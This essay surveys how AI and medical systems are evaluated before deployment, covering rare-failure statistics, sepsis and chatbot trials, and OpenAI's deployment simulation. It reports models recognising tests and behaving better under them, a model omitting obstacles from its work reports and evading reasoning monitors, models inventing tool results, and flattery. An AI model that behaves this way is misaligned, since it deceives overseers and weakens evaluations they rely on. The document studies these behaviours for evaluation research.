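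Suppose engineers suspect that the tool loses X-rays mainly when the patient's details are incomplete, which happens for 1 X-ray in 100. They test 600 X-rays, half of them with incomplete details. Such X-rays are 50 times as common in the test as in real use, so the engineers count each loss among them as a fiftieth of a loss when estimating the overall loss rate. If the tool loses none of these 300, the loss rate among such X-rays is at most about 1 in 100, and they add at most about 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate. A random sample would have needed about 30,000 X-rays to include 300 with incomplete details.

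But the 300 ordinary X-rays in the test cannot rule out a loss rate of 1 in 100 among such X-rays either, which would mean nearly 2,000 losses a year. The engineers need some other reason to believe that ordinary X-rays are safe. If they are wrong about which X-rays are more likely to be lost, the estimate becomes very unstable. One loss among the incomplete X-rays would give an estimated overall rate of 1 in 30,000, while one loss among the ordinary ones would give 1 in 300. The method therefore works best for people who can already explain the failure.

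### Extrapolating from near misses

A clean trial normally records only that nothing went wrong. With a language model, testers can also measure how likely a failure was. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating the chance that each query will produce a given bad output. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request 98 times in 100 and comply twice. A single trial would probably show only a refusal, but repeated sampling would reveal the risk.

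The team, mostly from the AI company Anthropic, found that the highest of these chances grew regularly with the number of queries they looked at. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one in a million (10^−6) chance of producing the bad output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10^−4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. The team fitted this kind of curve to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extended it to far more queries than they had tested.

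One test of the forecasts used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent were, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Only 34 per cent were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten.

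The same data can give the chance of at least one bad output across a whole release. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad output, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. A developer who looked only for queries that reliably break the model would miss this risk.

Jones and colleagues never forecast for more than about a thousand times as many queries as they tested, while a popular chatbot handles billions. They think the curve would extend further but did not check. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not learn from failed attempts. The forecast relies on near misses, so it would leave out failures caused by a hidden trigger if queries without the trigger gave no sign of it.

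### When trials are not independent

All these methods become less reliable when the trials resemble each other too closely. Suppose the tool's losses depend on the make of X-ray machine, and the 3,000 clean X-rays came from ten makes. The hospital has then run only ten trials for this fault rather than 3,000, and the bound is 26 per cent of makes instead of 1 X-ray in 1,000. Failures can also cluster in service, as Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes did. Someone who counted each entry as an independent event would be too confident about the rate.

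Even a suspicion that trials are not independent can limit what they prove. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 75 per cent confident that software fails at most once in 100,000 uses and wants to claim at most once in 10,000. If the assessor allows some chance that the trials are correlated, confidence in the claim first rises and then falls as trials without failure accumulate. This is because software that fails once in 100,000 uses should have failed by the millionth trial. If it has not, it is more likely that the trials were all too easy or that the testers were not noticing failures. This problem does not arise for software that might be completely free of faults, but nobody expects a large neural network to be fault-free.

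Adversaries weaken the argument further, because they choose the inputs. Suppose testers send a chatbot 3,000 random requests and none gets a dangerous answer. They can then say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 such request in 1,000 would succeed. At that rate, someone making similar requests at random would need about 1,000 attempts on average, which a computer can send in an afternoon. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer. A safety claim that covers attackers must therefore address how hard a failure is to find and how quickly the operator would notice someone looking for one.

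### What would settle the dispute

Based on the arithmetic, trials before fielding can support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 X-rays if they represent real use, but they cannot by themselves support a claim of one death in 100 million miles or one catastrophe in a billion hours. The remaining disagreement is about whether prior evidence, weighted samples and extrapolation can be trusted to support claims about these rarer failures.

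Developers could test that by publishing forecasts before fielding and comparing them with what happens. Before entering a new city, for example, a driverless taxi company could publish the rate of injury crashes it expects, with a range. Over 10 million miles, there would be about 7 such crashes at Waymo's overall rate and about 38 at the human rate, so the company would soon find out if its forecast was badly wrong. A chatbot developer could forecast the number of dangerous answers in the first hundred million conversations after release, if it then checked enough of those conversations to estimate the actual number. A run of accurate forecasts from several developers, including forecasts for new versions, would be good evidence that these methods work for failures of about that frequency.

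For the rarest failures, such a record is unlikely to exist in time. To justify starting with 90 per cent confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, an assessor might want to see that at least nine in ten cars with similar evidence were that safe. By the same bound as before, the assessor would need 29 successes out of 29. Showing each success from driving alone would take about 27 billion miles without a death, and Waymo's whole fleet would need nearly 140 years to drive that far at its pace in the spring of 2026.

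## Whether behaviour under test carries over to use

A trial can support a claim of 1 lost X-ray in 10,000 only if the tool behaves in the hospital as it did in the trial. The five views also disagree about how far evaluators can assume this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how general-purpose AI performs in tests before release and how it performs in the real world.

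Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored similarly to more reliable models on benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

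Behaviour in use can differ from behaviour under test for three reasons, each needing a different remedy. The cases may differ, the users and workplace may differ, or the system may detect the test and change its behaviour. If a hospital using an X-ray tool has a larger share of portable X-rays than the supplier's test set, reweighting the test results can correct the forecast. If the night shift ignores the tool's flags, no set of test images will reveal it. The third cause mainly concerns language models, since the X-ray tool cannot detect whether an image comes from a test or a patient.

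### Different patients: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies records software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

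In the study, Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, meaning that it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63 per cent of the time. Epic and a Colorado hospital group had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Habib (2021) notes in an editorial on the study that the model raised alerts on 18 per cent of stays but identified only 33 per cent of the sepsis cases. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

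The difference in Michigan's patients only partly explains why the model failed. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used a definition it thought mattered more to patients, so the two AUROCs measure how well the model predicts different things.

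Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They applied one definition of sepsis to 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems and tested both the original model and a second version that Epic released in 2022.

| Version | Developer's AUROC | AUROC in outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 in the 2021 Michigan study; 0.65 to 0.84 at the four health systems |
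| Second | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 at the same four |

The first version's results varied widely even with a single definition, so where a hospital tests a model matters. Epic's forecast for the second version was much more accurate, though it was too low at two of the four sites. Each site had adjusted the second version to its own past patients before use, which may explain part of the improvement.

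A hospital cannot work out from a good AUROC which score should trigger an alert. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed one of 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. At the thresholds that caught 60 per cent, between 13 and 26 per cent of alerts were correct, depending on the site.

The study also excluded some of the sickest patients from its AUROCs: those who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 10 per cent of sepsis cases at one site and 30 per cent at another. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital check the model on its own patients. For the X-ray tool, the hospital group should therefore set the alert level using its own images, even if the supplier's overall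 figures prove accurate.

### The same model with and without its users

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much users can change a result. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on what the patient should do in each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

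The team recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth, a control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they thought relevant.

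| Who answers | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants with a language model did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action. They did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of success on that task were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

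The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, often because participants had left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the team read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants also often failed to use what the models told them. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

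The team also tried two tests without human participants, and neither predicted these results well. The first gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions. In some cases, a model scored above 80 per cent where participants using it scored below 20. The second replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, but their scores were unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult. They were also too consistent, choosing the right course of action either every time or never in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario.

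Participants in the experiment were imagining an illness, and someone in pain might describe symptoms more carefully, or less. The models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 versions of ChatGPT on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement in newer models, but no users took part.

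Trained users can do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked on cases of joint and immune disease. Those with a language model gave the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, and those without one 32.4 per cent. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can judge the suggestions they receive. The results of a user trial therefore apply only to similar users.

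*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the information that users leave out a "preformulation gap", meaning the difference between what a patient first says and the tidy case description in a test. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. In an older study that the paper cites, the diagnosis a doctor reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients. The paper proposes testing whether a model asks the important questions before it gives advice.

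A test can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), researchers asked five newer models how urgently patients needed care. The models were right 63.6 per cent of the time in an exam format and 70.1 per cent when the same kinds of problem arrived as ordinary messages. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 was right in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter from A to D, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. The messages came from researchers, so the study does not show how the models would do with real patients.

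Nobody has yet settled whether the loss Bean and colleagues found persists with current models. A trial comparing the Chinese model DeepSeek with a search engine may help. It aimed to recruit 6,360 people, according to the trial listing site Syfrah, and has finished.

### Replaying real conversations

If a chatbot already has users, its developer can reduce the first two causes by testing the next model on what those users wrote. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with a five-step procedure called deployment simulation.

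1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing details that identify the users. Cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages.
2. Let the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a way of grading each known kind and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
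5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way. Check whether the forecast missed any kinds of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction and how close the predicted rates were.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, with a language model doing the grading. Eleven categories covered content that OpenAI does not allow, such as help with violent crime, and nine covered conduct such as lying about the use of tools.

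The main comparison was with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a category of misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

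The predicted rates also matched the real ones well overall, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so even a simple forecast can score well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

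### Where the simulation failed

Before checking the results for GPT-5.4, the team registered a prediction that the simulation would beat this simple forecast, but it did not. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would arise by chance about two-thirds of the time.

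Four of the categories show how mixed the results were. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Presenting something as true when its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

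In the first two rows, the simulation predicted changes that nobody could have learned from the old rates. In the last row, its forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while repeating the old rate would have been too low by a factor of 3. The simulation beat the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers do not know before release which categories will change, so they cannot choose the better method for each.

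Williams and colleagues investigated the errors by having GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. The model and the conversations then matched real use, so any remaining difference in the rates had to come from the replay environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team thinks the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the real product, and they have since fixed this. They can check whether the fix is enough when the next models are released.

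The timing also weakens the evidence. The team filed its first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and filed new ones after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The final forecasts of the rates were better than those from the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But the team corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results, so it does not treat this as confirmation.

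Replaying conversations is likely to miss the rarest failures. One that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. New kinds of misbehaviour are also hard to find. The search would have found the calculator trick before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but that is only one example, and a fairly common behaviour. In the 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, the team could expect to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least about 3 times in 100,000. Misbehaviour just below that rate could still occur nearly 3,000 times in 100 million conversations.

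### When the system can act

An agent that edits files or sends messages is harder to replay. The new model may do real damage if it uses the real tools, but the test is unrealistic if it has no working tools. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave the second model the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to information on the network.

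A third model then compared real records with simulated ones. It mistook the simulated record for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, compared with 11.6 per cent without the extra information. This is good evidence that the records look realistic to a language model, but weaker evidence that the new model will misbehave as often in simulation as in real use, because the third model may miss a detail that would have triggered the misbehaviour.

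OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a simulation that compared two models on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a comparison can still be valid despite some errors in the simulated environment, provided that they affect both models about equally.

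Some companies use simulation only to screen out faulty versions of a system before testing the rest on real users, which does not require the simulated failure rate to equal the real one. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tries out changes to its customer service agents on simulated customers. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the method caught agents that failed to use their tools properly. Nubank then tests the remaining versions on real customers and makes its final decision from those results.

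### What outsiders can check

Only OpenAI has its recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried a public substitute, WildChat. It contains chats from 2023 and 2024 by people who agreed to publish them in return for free access to ChatGPT. The team replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three models.

The forecasts were less accurate than those made from OpenAI's own recent data, but still useful. They were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75. They were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 64 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50 per cent. People used chatbots differently in 2023, and few chats from that year involve the tools that current models rely on.

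Outsiders also find it harder to detect several kinds of misbehaviour, such as a model stating something it has reason to think false, because developers do not usually publish a model's full reasoning. Without the reasoning, the average error for these kinds of misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although chance could explain the difference.

An outside group could therefore use public chats to compare models from different companies, or to question a developer's claim that some misbehaviour has become rarer. It could check its own forecast only if the developer published the real rates after release or let an auditor measure them, because those rates come from private conversations.

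### Recognising a test

Replayed conversations also have the advantage of looking like real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or a real user. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from ordinary tests of ability or conduct as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations, many of which were from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The rate for replayed conversations was close to that for real ones.

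Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution", gave the tests away. But the high figures show only that the model can recognise a test when asked. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases in behavioural tests, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. It may have recognised tests more often than this, since a model can notice a test without writing it down.

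Recognition distorts a forecast only if the model also behaves differently because of it. Let d be the share of tasks that a model takes to be tests. If the tasks are otherwise alike, then

rate in use − rate in tests = (d in tests − d in use) × (rate when it suspects no test − rate when it suspects one)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real tasks for tests, it will misbehave in 95 of every 100,000 real tasks but only 1 of every 100,000 test tasks. If suspecting a test does not change its behaviour, the two rates will be equal even if it recognises every test.

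OpenAI now distinguishes "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, from "oversight gaming", which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result. A model that thinks "this looks like a test" and then does the task normally is metagaming but not gaming oversight.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The second factor in the formula is much harder to measure than the first. One way to measure it is to interfere with the model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that had remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of one set of tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that researchers found patterns of internal activity linked to fake or suspicious situations and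 suppressed them. The model then mentioned tests less and, in some cases, misbehaved more.

Recognition therefore seems to have explained some of the good behaviour. It did not explain all of it, because the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models with those patterns suppressed. The experiment is also ambiguous, because a model that is less sensitive to suspicious content may behave worse for reasons unrelated to testing, such as failing to notice that an email is a trick.

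GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how hard it is to interpret a clean result. OpenAI gave it difficult hacking puzzles and planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test software, where an honest solver would not look. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get the planted answer most of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of these runs. Astra may therefore have avoided the planted answer because it had become more honest or because it recognised the trap.

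OpenAI updated its system card six days after release to acknowledge that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. According to the news site Forkast, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

The trend continued in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to an OpenAI finding quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It did about as well as its predecessor on most tests of its conduct, but more often left out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

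Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The formula only partly supports his worry. When a model recognises tests more often, a good score is less informative, but this does not show that the model behaves worse in use. The extra omissions are easier to interpret, because they are failures that occurred despite any attempt to look good. The decline in monitoring may matter more in the long run, because evaluators have mostly measured recognition by reading models' written reasoning.

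These findings also make the result for replayed conversations less reassuring. Williams and colleagues measured recognition with GPT-5.2, and a newer model may notice differences between a replay and real use that GPT-5.2 missed.

### How the five views fare

This evidence most strongly supports representative sampling. A random sample of real conversations predicted changes in misbehaviour better than prompts chosen for their difficulty, and it gave the model fewer signs that it was being tested. But the sample has to include the right users as well as the right cases. Exam questions on the right illnesses failed to predict how well members of the public would do using the system. The method also can't be used for a product with no past users, because there are no conversations to replay.

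Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors to the replay software, which gives some support to the view that people should explain a system before predicting its behaviour. The overall accuracy figure did not reveal the cause, and once the team found it, they knew what to repair. But a capability profile of a model working alone would have missed most of the failures in the medical study, because they arose in the interaction between the model and its users.

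Evaluation awareness does the most harm to the search for worst outcomes. The tests used in this search are often contrived and so easy to recognise. Its safety claims also often depend on a model not doing something, which is much weaker evidence if the model knew it was being tested. The poor record of challenging prompts matters less here, because they are meant to find serious failures and OpenAI does not present them as estimates of how often failures occur. Ordinary replays cannot replace them for events as rare as one in 10 million.

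The sepsis model is a strong argument for gathering evidence in service, because its alert settings had to differ from one hospital to the next. OpenAI's data also support doing so. In many categories, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was changing the models' instructions during that time. But somebody has to collect the evidence. Hospitals had been using the first sepsis model for about three years when the Michigan study appeared, and more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025.

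Those who favour an explicit argument can turn the three causes into sub-claims: that the test cases resemble those in use, that the testers resemble the users, and that the system would behave the same whether or not it suspected a test. If each sub-claim needs its own support, an author cannot use a million test questions to hide the lack of a user trial. But if a model recognises all of a developer's tests, ten good results share the same weakness and together are little stronger as evidence than one.

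### What would settle it

Before fielding a product, suppliers could publish a forecast for each new hospital, giving a range for the share of alerts that will be correct. If most results at sites that had not adjusted the product fell within these ranges, buyers could rely more on tests from elsewhere. Otherwise, every hospital would need its own trial.

Researchers could repeat the medical study with current models and new participants, after asking evaluators to predict the result from tests of the models alone. Trials with users can be large. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in working clinics that analysed 9,347 patient visits. The language model cost about 4 cents per patient. However, the users in that trial were health workers, so a chatbot for the public still needs a trial with the public.

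Deployment simulation needs a longer track record. OpenAI and other developers could file forecasts before each release, leave them unchanged, and have an outside auditor check whether they predicted behaviour better than the previous model's rates did. If the simulation still had no overall advantage after several releases with the improved software, developers would have little reason to trust the rates it predicts, although it might remain useful for finding new kinds of misbehaviour.

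To test whether evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour, evaluators need to vary only its suspicion that it is being tested. They could give the model the same tasks in two forms, one resembling ordinary work and the other with the usual signs of a test, and compare how often it misbehaves. They would need about 23,500 tasks in each form to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 1 and 2 failures in 1,000. They would also have to confirm that the model did not suspect that the ordinary-looking tasks were tests, which becomes harder as models become less likely to mention such suspicions in their written reasoning.

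## What decision-makers need from the evidence and how they use it

An accurate forecast helps only if the person deciding whether to field the system receives it, understands it and takes it into account. Evaluators tend to assume that better evidence leads to better decisions, while others think extra testing often causes more harm through delay than it prevents by catching mistakes, and both can be right. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), armed forces without proper assurance risk using AI too soon, while it is still unsafe, or too late, after missing valuable opportunities.

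### The evaluator's judgement and the decision to field

The person who decides whether to field a system must weigh the evaluator's judgement of what it will do along with how much the organisation needs it, what it costs and what happens before it is fielded.

Suppose that without the X-ray tool, 60 urgent patients a year wait twelve hours for a radiologist, and the evaluators forecast 16 with it. If they are right, delaying the tool for another three months of testing would mean about 11 more long waits. But the evaluators also see some chance that they have misjudged the night shift, and that the tool would lead to 120 long waits a year. If more testing would show whether they have, and nobody would otherwise notice the problem for a year, the delay is worthwhile when that chance is above about 15 per cent. If staff would notice within a month and switch the tool off, the chance would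 have to be above about 69 per cent.

The evaluators can estimate the chance that they are wrong, but the managers know more about the consequences of waiting and how quickly staff would react. An evaluator who softens a poor result because the hospital badly needs the tool makes the managers' decision without telling them.

A fixed pass mark can also hide this choice. The National Academies committee warned that if the Air Force writes requirements for AI as it does for hardware, it will probably delay useful systems. It might even reject a system for missing one narrow requirement, although the system did better than expected in tests.

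### A report in six lines

A useful report gives performance by condition, the uncertainty, what nobody tested, the assumptions, and what would change the verdict. For the X-ray tool, it could be as short as this:

1. The tool will miss about 480 of next year's 4,000 urgent cases (probably between 390 and 570), and up to 16 urgent patients will wait twelve hours.
2. In tests on 500 urgent cases of each type, it found 96 per cent on standard X-rays (margin of error 2 points) and 80 per cent on portable ones (4 points).
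3. Nobody has tested it on infants, on patients with metal implants or with any later version of the software.
4. The forecast assumes that half of urgent cases come from portable machines and that the radiologists' reports are correct.
5. It also assumes that on the busiest nights, ward staff phone about three-quarters of the patients the tool has missed. If they phone about only a quarter, up to 28 patients will wait twelve hours.
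6. The hospital should withdraw its approval if staff phone about fewer than 6 in 10 of these patients, because long waits could then exceed its limit of 20 a year.

The single score, "finds 88 per cent of urgent cases", would be correct, but a manager who had only that score could do little except accept or refuse the tool. With the six lines, the manager could also keep patients with implants out of the reordered queue and have someone count the phone calls.

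Schwartz and Waters similarly complain that a language model's reported "11% hallucination rate" rarely comes with an explanation of what the 11 per cent is a percentage of, which users it applies to and under what conditions. They add that leaders often want to know whether a tool saves staff time or creates rework, and whether it shifts liability onto frontline workers. The six lines do not cover those questions either, so a hospital that cares about them needs a trial with its own staff.

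Supporters of the five views would disagree about which line matters most. A statistician would probably start with the rates for each type of X-ray, while someone looking for the worst outcomes would probably start with the patients nobody tested.

### Who decides

In UK defence, the level of risk determines who can approve a system. JSP 936 requires a team to rate the ethical risk of each use of AI, including possible harm to people, by combining likelihood and impact.

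| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the department's top civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

Teams must also tell the official who is responsible for the risk what conditions the AI is meant for, which known security weaknesses remain, and which failures the design cannot prevent.

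The Ministry of Defence bases the rating on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all safeguards are in place and working as intended. This is sensible when the safeguards are proven. But suppose a targeting aid would be rated severe on its own and moderate if an officer checks every suggestion. If the officer approves everything without looking, the risk is still severe, yet the decision has gone to people who normally handle moderate risks. Someone at the higher level should therefore check the evidence that a safeguard works before it lowers the rating.

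The department wants people at the lowest appropriate level to manage risks, so that safeguards do not slow development too much. Those levels therefore need people who can read an evaluation. CSIS notes that judging whether AI works as intended takes specialists, who are scarce. When the department's organisations reported on their use of AI in 2025, all of them named the shortage of qualified staff as their biggest challenge.

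### Independent testers and the Pentagon's test office

People who have spent years building or buying a system usually want it to pass its tests. Congress therefore created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to independently assess US weapons tests. The armed forces run most of the tests, and DOT&E's staff check that they are well designed and properly run and that the data support the conclusions.

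In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its civilian staff to 30 and end its contractors' support within a week. His main reasons, given in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), were that the office had taken on redundant work that the law did not require, which hampered the rapid fielding of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

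Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes Hegseth's wider argument: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, he would accept more flawed purchases to get new weapons to troops sooner. Like the hospital's choice about further testing, this could be right, but only if someone estimates both risks. The cuts removed many of the people who estimate the risk of a flawed purchase.

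*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025) quotes former officials who disagreed about the cuts to the Defense Department's test office. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, argued that the managers and builders of a weapon may not admit that they tested it badly. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, said the office was useful but burdensome. He said its scope had grown over the years and that scaling it back might make some sense.

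The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes. They had also left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they did not know. Staff told GAO that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO did not identify any such weapon.

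The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Part of the fall came about because some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's faster purchasing routes, which is a clearer sign of weaker oversight. Staff feared that the armed forces could use this route to avoid some tests.

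The review also shows how outsiders depend on others for access to data. A contractor managed DOT&E's test data, and the Pentagon disrupted the office's access for about two months when it stopped the contract.

Independent testing does not have to be slow. In December 2025, GAO compared Pentagon policies with the practices of leading companies, which test repeatedly during development, and concluded that using these practices more widely could speed up weapons purchases. Some of the delay that critics blame on testers may therefore come from bringing them in too late.

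The office has recovered a little. GAO counted 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, compared with 126 before the cuts. But two Democrats in Congress wrote in a letter that the Pentagon had taken all of the office's public annual reports off its website by the end of July (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also complained that, as of May, the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts.

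The Pentagon says it removed the reports because enemies could use AI to map American weaknesses from their unclassified details, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*. That danger may be real, but removing the reports also makes it harder for the public to learn that a weapon does not work. The policy could change in 2027. Senator Jack Reed, who called the staff cuts "reckless and damaging", is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

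### When OpenAI released a model and when it held one back

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users excessively. According to OpenAI, its tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not explicitly identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no specific test for it.

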